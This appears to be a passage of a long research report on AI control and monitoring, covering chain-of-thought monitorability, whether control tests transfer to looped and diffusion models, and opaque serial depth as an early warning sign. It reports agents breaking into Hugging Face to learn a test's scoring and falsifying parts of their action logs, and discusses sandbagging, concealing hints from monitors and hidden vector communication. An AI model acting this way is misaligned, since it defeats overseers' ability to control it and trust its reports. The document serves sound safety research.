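Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, working from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included raw chains of thought. A log of actions could have shown that agents broke into Hugging Face and looked for data about the test. The reasoning and messages also let METR judge why they did it. The agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's scoring worked, and less in stealing answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

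Knowing why agents attack can help developers prevent it. If agents attack because they can't solve a task, developers can remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. That group made up only 22% of the test's 898 tasks.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. A log that looks complete is therefore weak evidence if the agent can influence what the system writes in it. Property 4, that the developer can log and block actions, requires a log that the agent can't alter. There was also so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Even with the reasoning available,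 the investigation depended on checkers that could misunderstand it.

#### The response

OpenAI has since tightened isolation and restrictions on internet access, and put more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring. Fortune reports that OpenAI also watches the agents' tools and actions more closely. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if the monitoring had been running at the time.

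That may be right about the models involved. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that OpenAI now relies heavily on one source of evidence, the chain of thought. OpenAI uses it to detect misbehaviour, used it to investigate the incident, and bases important evidence of Astra's alignment on it. If chains of thought became uninformative, all three would become less reliable at once, just as models became more capable of attacks like the one in July. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that its results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

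Most people outside AI companies already study incidents without seeing the agent's reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the agent's chain of thought because it may be sensitive. The METR investigation was an exception, and it required OpenAI's agreement.

### Whether research on language models helps with other systems

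Black-box measures are the easiest part of control research to carry over to a system that isn't a language model. An evaluator can put the new system in the same simulated office, give it the same opportunity to steal a password, and see whether it does. The software that runs the tests and searches the results can stay largely the same. A robot that takes no written instructions would need to receive the task in a different way, but the test would measure the same behavior.

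Researchers could also repeat many experiments on a new architecture. In one, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. In another, a team rewards a model for cheating on simple tasks and checks whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. The results might differ, but researchers would already know how to set up the experiments and which mistakes to avoid. This assumes they could train the new system to do specific things and that it wasn't vastly more capable than people.

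Language models could also help indirectly. They will probably do much of the work of building whatever comes next, so a language model that doesn't sabotage that work, and makes a real effort on safety problems where people can't easily check the result, is valuable even if its successor has a completely different design. A trusted language model could then monitor the new system's actions, provided it understood them (property 5). This would be much easier for an agent that writes code than for one that controls a chemical plant by sending thousands of small adjustments. But better language models would also speed up the development of the new systems, perhaps before anyone knew how to control them.

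#### Different systems may generalise differently

The main objection to direct transfer is that the same test could produce results that mean something different on a new system. Suppose a set of questions reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. The questions might work because language models learn from human writing, where flattery in one conversation tends to go with flattery in another. An agent that learned by trial and error might pass the test by answering every question bluntly, and still mislead people whenever that earned a reward.

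Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave are useful only if the trained misbehaviour resembles what might arise by accident. That resemblance is already uncertain for language models, and it could be closer or weaker for another architecture. New systems might also be better at recognising tests.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the test measures. If a system breaks into a secure network during a test, it has the ability to do so, whatever its architecture. If it tries and fails, it may lack the ability or may be sandbagging. If it has the opportunity to break in and leaves the network alone, the result is evidence about its later behaviour only if the system generalises roughly as the evaluators expect. Tests that demonstrate an ability should therefore transfer well to new architectures, while tests meant to show good intentions need fresh evidence for each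 kind of system.

Control depends less than alignment does on the AI having good intentions, so this objection weakens it less. The objection still matters for control evaluations, because a red team has to bring out the system's full ability to cause harm, and methods that do this for a language model may not work on a system with a different architecture.

### Whether tools for reading internal states would transfer

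White-box tools might transfer better than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. One important method is sparse decomposition, which rewrites an internal vector $h$ as a combination of many possible components, only a few of which are active at once:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the network's internal space, and $a_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. Researchers work out what a direction represents by looking at when it is active. For example, a direction that becomes active mainly when a program prompts for a password may represent something to do with logging in.

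A sparse description is plausible for networks other than Transformers, because a system with broad knowledge needs only a small part of it for any one task. People can also follow ten active components more easily than ten thousand. Systems that learn about the same world may develop similar internal concepts. If they do, researchers could match an unfamiliar component in a new system to one they already understand in a language model. They might also train a translator that converts the new system's internal states into English.

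The method would carry over, but researchers would still have to refit the components or retrain the translator for each new network, and check that the resulting descriptions were true. There is little evidence so far that this would work. It comes from a small looped model and from attempts to move internal states between models.

#### Huginn

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* reports on a 30-hour research project that tried to read the intermediate states of Huginn, the looped research model from 2025. The project used the logit lens, a tool that shows which words the model would favour if it had to answer from a given intermediate state. The standard version produced nothing interpretable. A modified version, which first passed each state through the layers that follow Huginn's loop, sometimes worked.

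For example, when Huginn added 732 and 359, the tool showed that the model's top choice for the third digit changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. The model gave the correct answer, 1091, after 32 loops, but it would have got that digit wrong if it had stopped after 16. In a problem about cakes in a bakery, the tool also picked up the word "adding".

This is an encouraging sign that researchers can adapt a tool quickly. The author found the modification during the project and later learned that another group had independently arrived at essentially the same one. But the tool mostly revealed provisional answers, such as that a model was leaning towards 9, which is far less informative than showing why a model is trying to disable a monitor. The problems were also very simple, and the project didn't test whether changing the states the tool read would change the model's reasoning.

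#### Moving internal states between models

If different models represent ideas in similar ways, it should be possible to convert one model's internal states into another's. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested this on four small open models. He trained a separate network to convert the states, then gave it the first model's state for a question it had not seen. He checked whether, among 20 candidate states, the one closest to the converted state was the second model's state for the same question.

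For three pairs of models that generate text from left to right, this worked for 9 or 10 of the 20 questions. For a pair that included the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads a whole text in both directions, it worked for only one, no better than guessing.

He then inserted converted states into the second model while it was writing, to see whether they affected its output. For one of the three left-to-right pairs, the text moved towards the correct question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none of 30 when he inserted the state for a wrong question. For the other two pairs, this didn't happen in any trial. Even the successes were vague. For example, after he inserted the state for a question about the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

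The positive result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is 0.05. All seven trials in which the two conditions differed favoured the correct state. The probability of seven differences all pointing the same way by luck, multiplied by three because he tested three pairs, is

$$3 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.047$$

With six successes instead of seven, the p-value would have been about 0.094, and the result would not have counted as significant. The 30 trials also came from only ten questions, with three attempts at each, so they provide less independent evidence than the calculation assumes.

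All four models are Transformers trained on text, so this is an easy test of transfer between architectures. The conversion failed completely for the model whose design differed most, although its training also differed. The study provides some evidence that similar models share concepts, but very little that a translator would work on a world model trained on video. Cárdenas Piepereit also warns that a reliable version of the technique would let agents communicate without text that an overseer could read.

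### Why outside access is not enough for an audit

An auditor with only a customer's access to a system can't use behavioural tests to rule out sandbagging, or to tell whether a developer has added loops or started to share a cache between them. The auditor may not even see the model's reasoning. UK AISI told OpenAI that when it tested Astra through the ordinary user interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it had planned to use for monitoring were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

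Davies and Bearman therefore argue that developers should give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, along with the architectural details that show whether the model needs to write it out. Without the reasoning, outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's figures for readability or detection. Developers have reason to hesitate, because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic has also warned that details of its architectures could leak. Davies and Bearman would restrict access to groups such as government bodies, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company.

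Several developers have already done part of this by sharing internal models and raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot assessment in early 2026. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the terms of access matter. METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

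Even with access to a model's reasoning, auditors couldn't always tell whether it is sandbagging, as OpenAI's results for Astra show. To find out, they might need to read the model's internal states or train it to do its best. Control evaluations already require similar access, since the red team trains the model to attack the safety measures. A permission rule or an action monitor can therefore be a black-box measure in daily use, but testing how well it works can still require access to the model's weights.

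## Testing results across model families, scaffolds and architectures

A monitor that catches 90% of harmful acts by one company's agent might catch far fewer by another company's agent. Researchers can check this by repeating the test on more systems, but how much they learn depends on how those systems differ.

The easiest way to vary a test is to run it on another developer's model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, for example, compares OpenAI's models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It found that most leading reasoning models are fairly monitorable, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one company's training recipe. But all of these models are Transformers that write out their reasoning, so the result isn't evidence about models that reason without writing it out.

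Studies often omit even this modest check. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it, but reasoned openly about a hint that took real computation to use. The LessWrong post *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires ...* notes that they tested only Google's Gemini models, and tries to repeat the test on other families. It would be a problem if the finding held only for Gemini, because it bears on property 1 (hard problems require written reasoning).

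Researchers can also keep the model and change the scaffold to test whether a result depends on the tools, memory and instructions around the model. Testing models with a different architecture is the most direct way to learn which results would still hold if the architecture changed, but it is also the hardest because few good models of this kind exist.

### Two ways to compare architectures

One experimental design changes a single feature of one model. For example, a researcher could run a looped model with four loops and then with eight. The weights and training data are the same in both runs, so the extra loops must have caused any difference beyond chance. This works only if the feature can be changed without retraining, and a model that allows this may be unusual.

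The other design compares a looped model with ordinary models of similar size or depth. It can cover more models, but the models also differ in training data, training methods and ability. If loops lowered a model's monitorability by ten points and better training raised it by twelve, the looped model would score two points higher than the ordinary one, and the loops would look harmless.

A control team could test how looping affects its results by converting an ordinary model into a looped one and comparing the two. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes how to do this by repeating some of the model's layers and continuing its training. To separate the effect of the loops from that of the extra training, the team would also need to train a second copy of the original for equally long without loops.

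### The study of looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, from October 2026, uses both basic designs. For the first, the researchers ran two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family at four (the default), six and eight loops. Going from four to eight loops raised the effective depth of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has 24 layers, from 96 to 192 layers, and that of the 2.6-billion-parameter model from 192 to 384.

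The tests cover eight tasks with 865 questions in total. In five tasks, the prompt includes the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it includes a fact that should affect the answer, such as a user preference. A monitor model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the tested model openly relied on this hint. Other versions of the tests add an instruction to conceal the hint, or a warning that a monitor is checking for signs of the hint's influence.

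A model may get the answer right without the hint, so the score has to allow for that. Let $X=1$ if the prompt includes the hint, $Y=1$ if the model answers correctly, and $Z=1$ if the monitor reports that the model relied on the hint. The smallest share of correct answers that the hint must account for is

$$R = \frac{E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0]}{E[Y \mid X=1]}$$

and the monitorability score is

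$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{E[Z \mid X=1, Y=1]}{R},\ 1\right)$$

For example, if a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it, then $R = 0.75$. If the monitor reports reliance on the hint in two of the four correct answers, the score is 0.5/0.75, or about 67%. If it reports reliance in three or four, the score is 100%. The researchers averaged the scores over questions where the hint helped at each of the three loop depths, so the scores for each depth cover the same questions.

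The table shows the scores, in per cent, when the researchers told the models to conceal the hint.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 6 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 6 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
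| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |

Monitorability fell sharply on Logic, Science and Engineering in the smaller model. In the larger model, it rose slightly on the same tasks at six loops and fell only at eight. On Health, it rose in one model and fell in the other, and it barely changed on the remaining tasks. When the monitor could also read the final answer, the smaller model's Logic score fell to 59.7% rather than 41.8%.

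The Logic result comes from a small sample. The task has only 50 questions, and the score leaves out those where the hint didn't help.

The researchers checked whether changes in accuracy or response length explained the decline in monitorability. Accuracy stayed about the same at greater depth, and changes in accuracy did not predict changes in monitorability. The models didn't write less either. The smaller model's average response under instructions to conceal grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. In GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought.

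The models referred to the hint differently depending on the number of loops, at least in the published examples. In one puzzle, the smaller model had to match five students to chapters of a philosophy book. With four loops, it treated the user's guess as its target and mentioned it repeatedly. With six, it used the guess to check its work. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

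#### The matched comparison

For the second design, the researchers compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models. Two were similar in size, two had a similar number of layers, and two had about as many layers as Nanbeige has if each layer is counted twice. Under normal instructions, Nanbeige's average score was 81.4%, while the others scored between 66.1% and 76.9%. With instructions to conceal the hint, Nanbeige scored 78.8%, and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. The researchers found no sign that looped models were systematically harder to monitor.

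The two findings are compatible. The Ouro test shows that extra loops can make the same model harder to monitor on some tasks. The matched comparison shows that one looped model, Nanbeige, is about as easy to monitor as other companies' models, which could be true even if looping makes it harder to monitor than it would otherwise be. Nanbeige also has an effective depth of only 44, less than half that of the shallowest Ouro setting, so it may not loop enough for the effect to appear. On Logic, where Ouro's monitorability fell most, Nanbeige scored higher than all six ordinary models when told to conceal the hint. Differences in training are a more likely explanation for this than Nanbeige's two loops.

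Neither finding is conclusive for larger models. The matched comparison includes only one looped model, and the study cites a September post by Kuhn and colleagues that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable in one setting.

#### Why the researchers set Huginn aside

Huginn seems ideal for this kind of test because it can run from a few loops to 64. On 700 school mathematics questions, its monitorability scores were below 1% at every loop count tested. Taken at face value, those scores would mean almost perfect concealment.

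But Huginn is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and it was too weak for the test. When the researchers supplied 15 as the user's guess, Huginn wrote "11 - 6 - 2 = 15" and answered 15. It had apparently copied the number into an unrelated calculation, so its chain of thought contained no real use of the hint for a monitor to find. Huginn was also very sensitive to the prompt's wording. When an earlier version of the prompt ended in a full stop instead of a comma, 57 of 100 responses contained only full stops. The researchers therefore left Huginn out of their main results.

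### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that differs more from an ordinary Transformer. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary model, so the two make an unusually close pair. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built both models.

DiffusionGemma revises its draft in rounds, passing the draft and a vector for every position in it from one round to the next. The draft is readable, but the vectors are not, at least by default. If nobody can read the vectors, the model's opaque serial depth (the longest computation without a readable step) is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4. If they are readable, it is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher estimate assumes 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

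To test whether the vectors were readable, the researchers reduced each one to its few most probable words using the logit lens, which other researchers have also tried on Huginn. When they kept only words with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks. In answers to 800 ordinary user prompts, more than 85% of these words matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text, even in the first rounds. This means DiffusionGemma was mostly passing along predictions of what it would write.

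It didn't do so every time. In one test, the researchers asked it to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" whenever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but a monitor could see it only in the saved drafts, not in the finished text.

The researchers then ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on both models and found them similarly monitorable. This is encouraging, particularly since DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder. But DiffusionGemma splits longer answers into many blocks of text and writes them one after another, much as an ordinary model writes words, so the tests may have mostly measured the part of its reasoning that works like an ordinary model's. The researchers also had to drop several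 tests because a model didn't react enough to the planted hint, and one because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

Engels and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma. The model's design pushes the vectors towards those that represent words, and a future model might lack that feature. They also think a lot of further training on outcomes alone might make a model's internal states harder to read.

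### The same model in another scaffold

A safety result can fail to carry over even when the model stays the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. In the paper's example, a questionnaire tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that an email says its weights will be replaced tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would.

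An agent in that position would see very different input, which might include lunch plans from a chat channel, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email that mentions an update. Nothing in it would indicate that the update concerned the agent or suggest making a copy. The agent would also have many possible actions instead of two. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young name two more differences, in how the system interacts with its surroundings and in its internal processing. Questionnaire answers would predict what the agent does only if behaviour stayed the same despite all four differences. They compare this to a personality questionnaire, which is useful only if people who score as extraverts also behave like extraverts. They call their case preliminary and say the question is still open.

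The argument is about what systems tend to do and excludes tests of ability. But its point about inputs also applies to many control tests, because they too use short, tidy scenarios.

#### How much scaffolds change safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolds by testing six leading models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with 60,112 scored answers in total. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One made the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls and combined the answers.

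On average, the first two scaffolds lowered the safety score by 0.8 percentage points each, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the effect of a scaffold differed greatly between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

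Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test format. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually meant that most of the model calls didn't include the answer options. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, even without that scaffold. A team that reported only that "the scaffold made the model less safe" might therefore be describing an effect of the changed question format.

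These results only partly support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. The results show that a score for the bare model can be badly wrong for a particular combination of model and scaffold. But the models were answering benchmark questions, so the study doesn't test what an agent does when it has the chance to cause harm. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which he says makes an independent replication important.

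Testing every combination of model and scaffold is expensive, and researchers often test only some. *ClawSafety* (2026) runs five models in one scaffold, OpenClaw, and one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two others. That covers seven of the fifteen possible combinations. Because only Sonnet changes scaffolds, these tests can't show whether a scaffold has opposite effects on two models, as Gringras found. One of the other two scaffolds, NemoClaw, also restricts network access and isolates files. If an agent did less harm in NemoClaw, those restrictions could be the reason, so researchers need to record whether a scaffold changes what the agent can do or only how the model receives its task.

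Raschka points out that developers typically train a model with one main scaffold in mind. A model might do badly in an unfamiliar scaffold and look less dangerous than it would be in its own, so a red team should include the developer's scaffold when it tests the model's abilities.

### Why many similar models count for little

Six model families may sound like a broad test, but if they all learned from similar text in similar ways, they may all be wrong about a new architecture in the same direction. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the problem. If $n$ results each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

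$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

An average of independent results would have variance $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be as informative, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Six model families with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 independent families. Adding more at the same correlation barely helps, because the total can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Two systems with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7. A team with money for one more test would therefore usually learn more from an unusual system than from a seventh Transformer.

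Here $r$ measures how similarly the families depart from the average over all the systems researchers care about, including ones nobody has built. No one knows its value, and it probably depends on the question. All the models in OpenAI's comparison may need written reasoning for the same structural reason, which suggests a high correlation for property 1. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 reacted to map-reduce in opposite ways, which suggests a much lower correlation for the effects of scaffolds. When the correlation is low, another ordinary model is well worth testing.

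### What to report

Researchers should report results separately for each model family and state the scaffold and, for looped models, the number of loops. An average can hide the most important finding. The smaller Ouro model's average score under instructions to conceal fell from 63.4% to 57.5% across all eight tasks, but its score on Logic fell by 36 points.

Researchers should also report the worst case, since an agent trying to cause harm could favour the tasks where monitoring is weakest. But the lowest of many noisy scores will look bad partly by chance, so they should rerun that test with new questions. They also need to check that the model could do the task at all. Without that check, Huginn would have been the worst case in the looped-model study for reasons unrelated to looping.

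The third thing to report is a result on an architecture that the team held out while designing the measure. The team builds and adjusts its monitor on ordinary Transformers, then tests it once on, say, a looped or diffusion model. Suppose the monitor catches 91%, 90% and 88% of harmful acts by agents from three Transformer families, but only 62% of those by the held-out model. The 62% is a better guide than the 83% average to what might happen after a change of architecture, although the monitor could do even worse on a different one. If the team then uses the held-out model to improve the monitor, it needs a new held-out architecture for the next test.

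### The alternatives are small and weak

The biggest problem with this kind of testing is the lack of suitable systems. The looped-model study left out agent and coding tasks, which matter most to control research, because they were too hard for the open looped models available. Some test systems are far smaller. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima looked for signs of cheating inside a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters. Her detectors scored perfectly, but so did a baseline detector given only the model's input, so the result is not evidence about the loops.

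Weak models can also make a new architecture look safer than it is. When the looped-model researchers warned the models about a monitor, the average score rose for Nanbeige and all six ordinary models. The monitor was reading text in which the models often discussed their plan to hide the hint. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much less once it knew about a monitor. A study of small models could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

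Evidence from stronger language models also has gaps. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the findings would apply in real use. None did well on the last point. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is low. The evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025. If it isn't clear that these results apply to real use of the same kind of system, there is even less reason to assume that they apply to another architecture.

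Tests on small models with alternative architectures are still useful for finding control measures that depend on the old design. If a monitor fails on a small looped model that can do the task and follow instructions, its developers learn of the problem before the change reaches a leading product. Success is weaker evidence, because a stronger model might behave differently. Testing several sizes would help show whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale. Ouro's Logic score fell by 36 points in the smaller model and 16 in the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A far larger looped model such as GLM-5.4 would be a much better test if researchers can read its full chain of thought and change the number of loops.

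## Early warning signs of an architecture change

Tests on small models can show which control measures a new design would break, but not when a leading developer will adopt that design. Researchers who learn of the planned adoption a year ahead may have time to rebuild a monitor. If they find out on release day, the old monitor is already in use on a kind of system it wasn't designed for.

A useful warning sign appears early, can be checked by people outside the company, and can't easily be gamed by a developer who improves the number without improving what it stands for. Someone should also have agreed beforehand what to do if the sign changes. Few signs do well on all four criteria. Anyone with access to a model's raw chain of thought would notice if it disappeared, but by then the new model would be in use. A company's decision to train a model that reasons in vectors comes much earlier,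 but outsiders usually can't see it.

Researchers can see some signs in a model's design before training, such as its number of layers and whether it passes internal states from one step to the next. Other signs, such as how often a monitor catches harmful acts, require a trained model. Acting on the early signs costs less because the developer hasn't yet paid for a training run that it will want to use, but the later signs measure more directly what a control team needs to know.

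### Opaque serial depth

The best-developed early sign is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a system can take without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took their way of counting steps from the theory of circuits. They break the network's computation down into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs give four sums, those give two, and those give the total. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, so making a network wider adds very little depth. The depth of a network that computes a function $f$ is then

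$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through that circuit from input to output. The size limit rules out a giant table of ready-made answers, which would need very few steps.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on that depth. Google DeepMind has released a program that calculates such a limit in seconds from an architecture's code, without a trained model. For the Gemma 3 models, its results were about 28% higher than hand calculations, which can take several hours.

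Calculating opaque depth from depth requires deciding which points in the computation count as readable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two methods for deciding. Researchers can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from its output at a given point, or they can ask what training optimised that output for. The first method needs a trained model, so it can't give an early warning.

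Redwood Research turned the second approach into a definite rule in September 2026 and published it as a paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned what to produce there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
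- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with an obvious assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has since changed the model so that those tokens stand for a different kind of data.

They also rule out any point through which developers send training corrections from later steps to earlier ones, because this can turn the output into a private code.

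An ordinary chain of thought meets these conditions. They exclude vectors, as well as extra tokens that the model learns to use as its own shorthand. They also exclude fluent-looking text that merely encodes a model's internal vectors. A chain of thought that later training has made hard to read still counts as readable. Redwood chose this deliberately, because nobody can know before training how garbled a chain of thought will become.

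#### A worked example

For a standard Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width (how many numbers each internal vector holds), $S$ is the context length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072. These are $2^{13}$ and $2^{17}$, so the depth is

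$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

The table shows what happens to this figure if a developer changes how the model reasons.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Four loops through all the layers for each token | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |
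| Lasting memory in vectors that the model can keep reading and rewriting | Grows with each use of the memory | No fixed limit |

A lasting memory made of text would leave the depth at 5,160, and so would messages in text from other agents.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They can't calculate the figure for closed models, but would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000. The version with latent reasoning is about 300 times deeper than the ceiling for open models, so it is easy to distinguish from current designs. The looped version is harder to distinguish because it is deeper than any of the open models but could be shallower than some closed ones. Looping alone doesn't put a model above the ceiling. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, which gives it fewer effective layers than the ordinary model in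 this example.

The rate of increase may therefore be more informative than the level. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters that a model uses for each token. By a standard rule for efficient training, that number grows with the square root of training compute, which has increased about fivefold a year. If these trends continue, depth will grow each year by a factor of

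$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

and double every three to four years. At that rate, ordinary models would take about seven years to match the increase from a move to four loops. A leading model that was suddenly several times deeper than its predecessor would almost certainly have a different design.

Researchers can compare depth figures only if they follow the same counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, while Redwood Research, which allows more powerful basic operations, gets 1,954. Figures from Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind for DiffusionGemma imply a depth of about 21,000 for Gemma 4, an open model. That would be above Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 if both groups counted the same way. A developer that wanted to look cautious could choose whichever method gave the lower figure, so developers should publish their method and also apply it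 to an open model.

#### False alarms and missed changes

Redwood Research admits to one clear false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a simple normalising calculation many times in each layer. Each layer does this twice, at 100 steps a time, which adds up to

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

steps over 61 layers. But each calculation involves only 16 numbers and nothing that the model has learned, so it can't contain any dangerous reasoning. Without these calculations, the longest path is 25% shorter. Redwood considers the high figure a flaw in its definition and suggests that developers justify such exceptions case by case. Kimi K3, another open model, is a less obvious case. It has a high depth for its number of layers because of a different way of passing information between tokens. Redwood finds that somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from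 stacked layers.

These errors are small compared with the thousandfold jump from latent reasoning. The changes that the measure misses are more serious for control research.

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents that already reason in vectors but write to each other in text. If it also lets them exchange vectors, the longest chain of steps may hardly grow, because each agent's chain was already very long. But the amount of connected computing that no overseer can read could grow a thousandfold. Redwood therefore proposes a second measure, the total computing done by a group of models that communicate without readable text. Even among ordinary agents, sharing stored vectors could allow a lot of hidden communication while lengthening the chain only a little.

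Depth also doesn't measure changes to the weights between jobs. Redwood counts training during a task, but it treats training between jobs as separate from the system and doesn't count it. A coding agent that learned from its users every night would still score 5,160 after a year, even if the results of its first-day safety tests no longer applied to it. A developer watching for the loss of property 2 (the deployed weights are the ones the developer tested) would do better to compare the weights directly.

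Text diffusion causes a third problem. A diffusion model that passes on only text drafts has about the same depth as an ordinary model, even though Redwood, too, expects the drafts to be harder to follow. Depth measures how much reasoning a system could do between readable points, not how well people would understand what they read there.

### Capability without written reasoning

A model's performance without written reasoning is a more direct sign, because it measures what the model can do with the depth it has. The LessWrong post that raised the shared-cache problem, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth ...*, reports one user's tests of OpenAI models under this condition. Astra succeeded half the time on tasks about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could do at the same success rate, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could. Yet Pachocki puts Astra's depth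 within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for how well a model performs without written reasoning.

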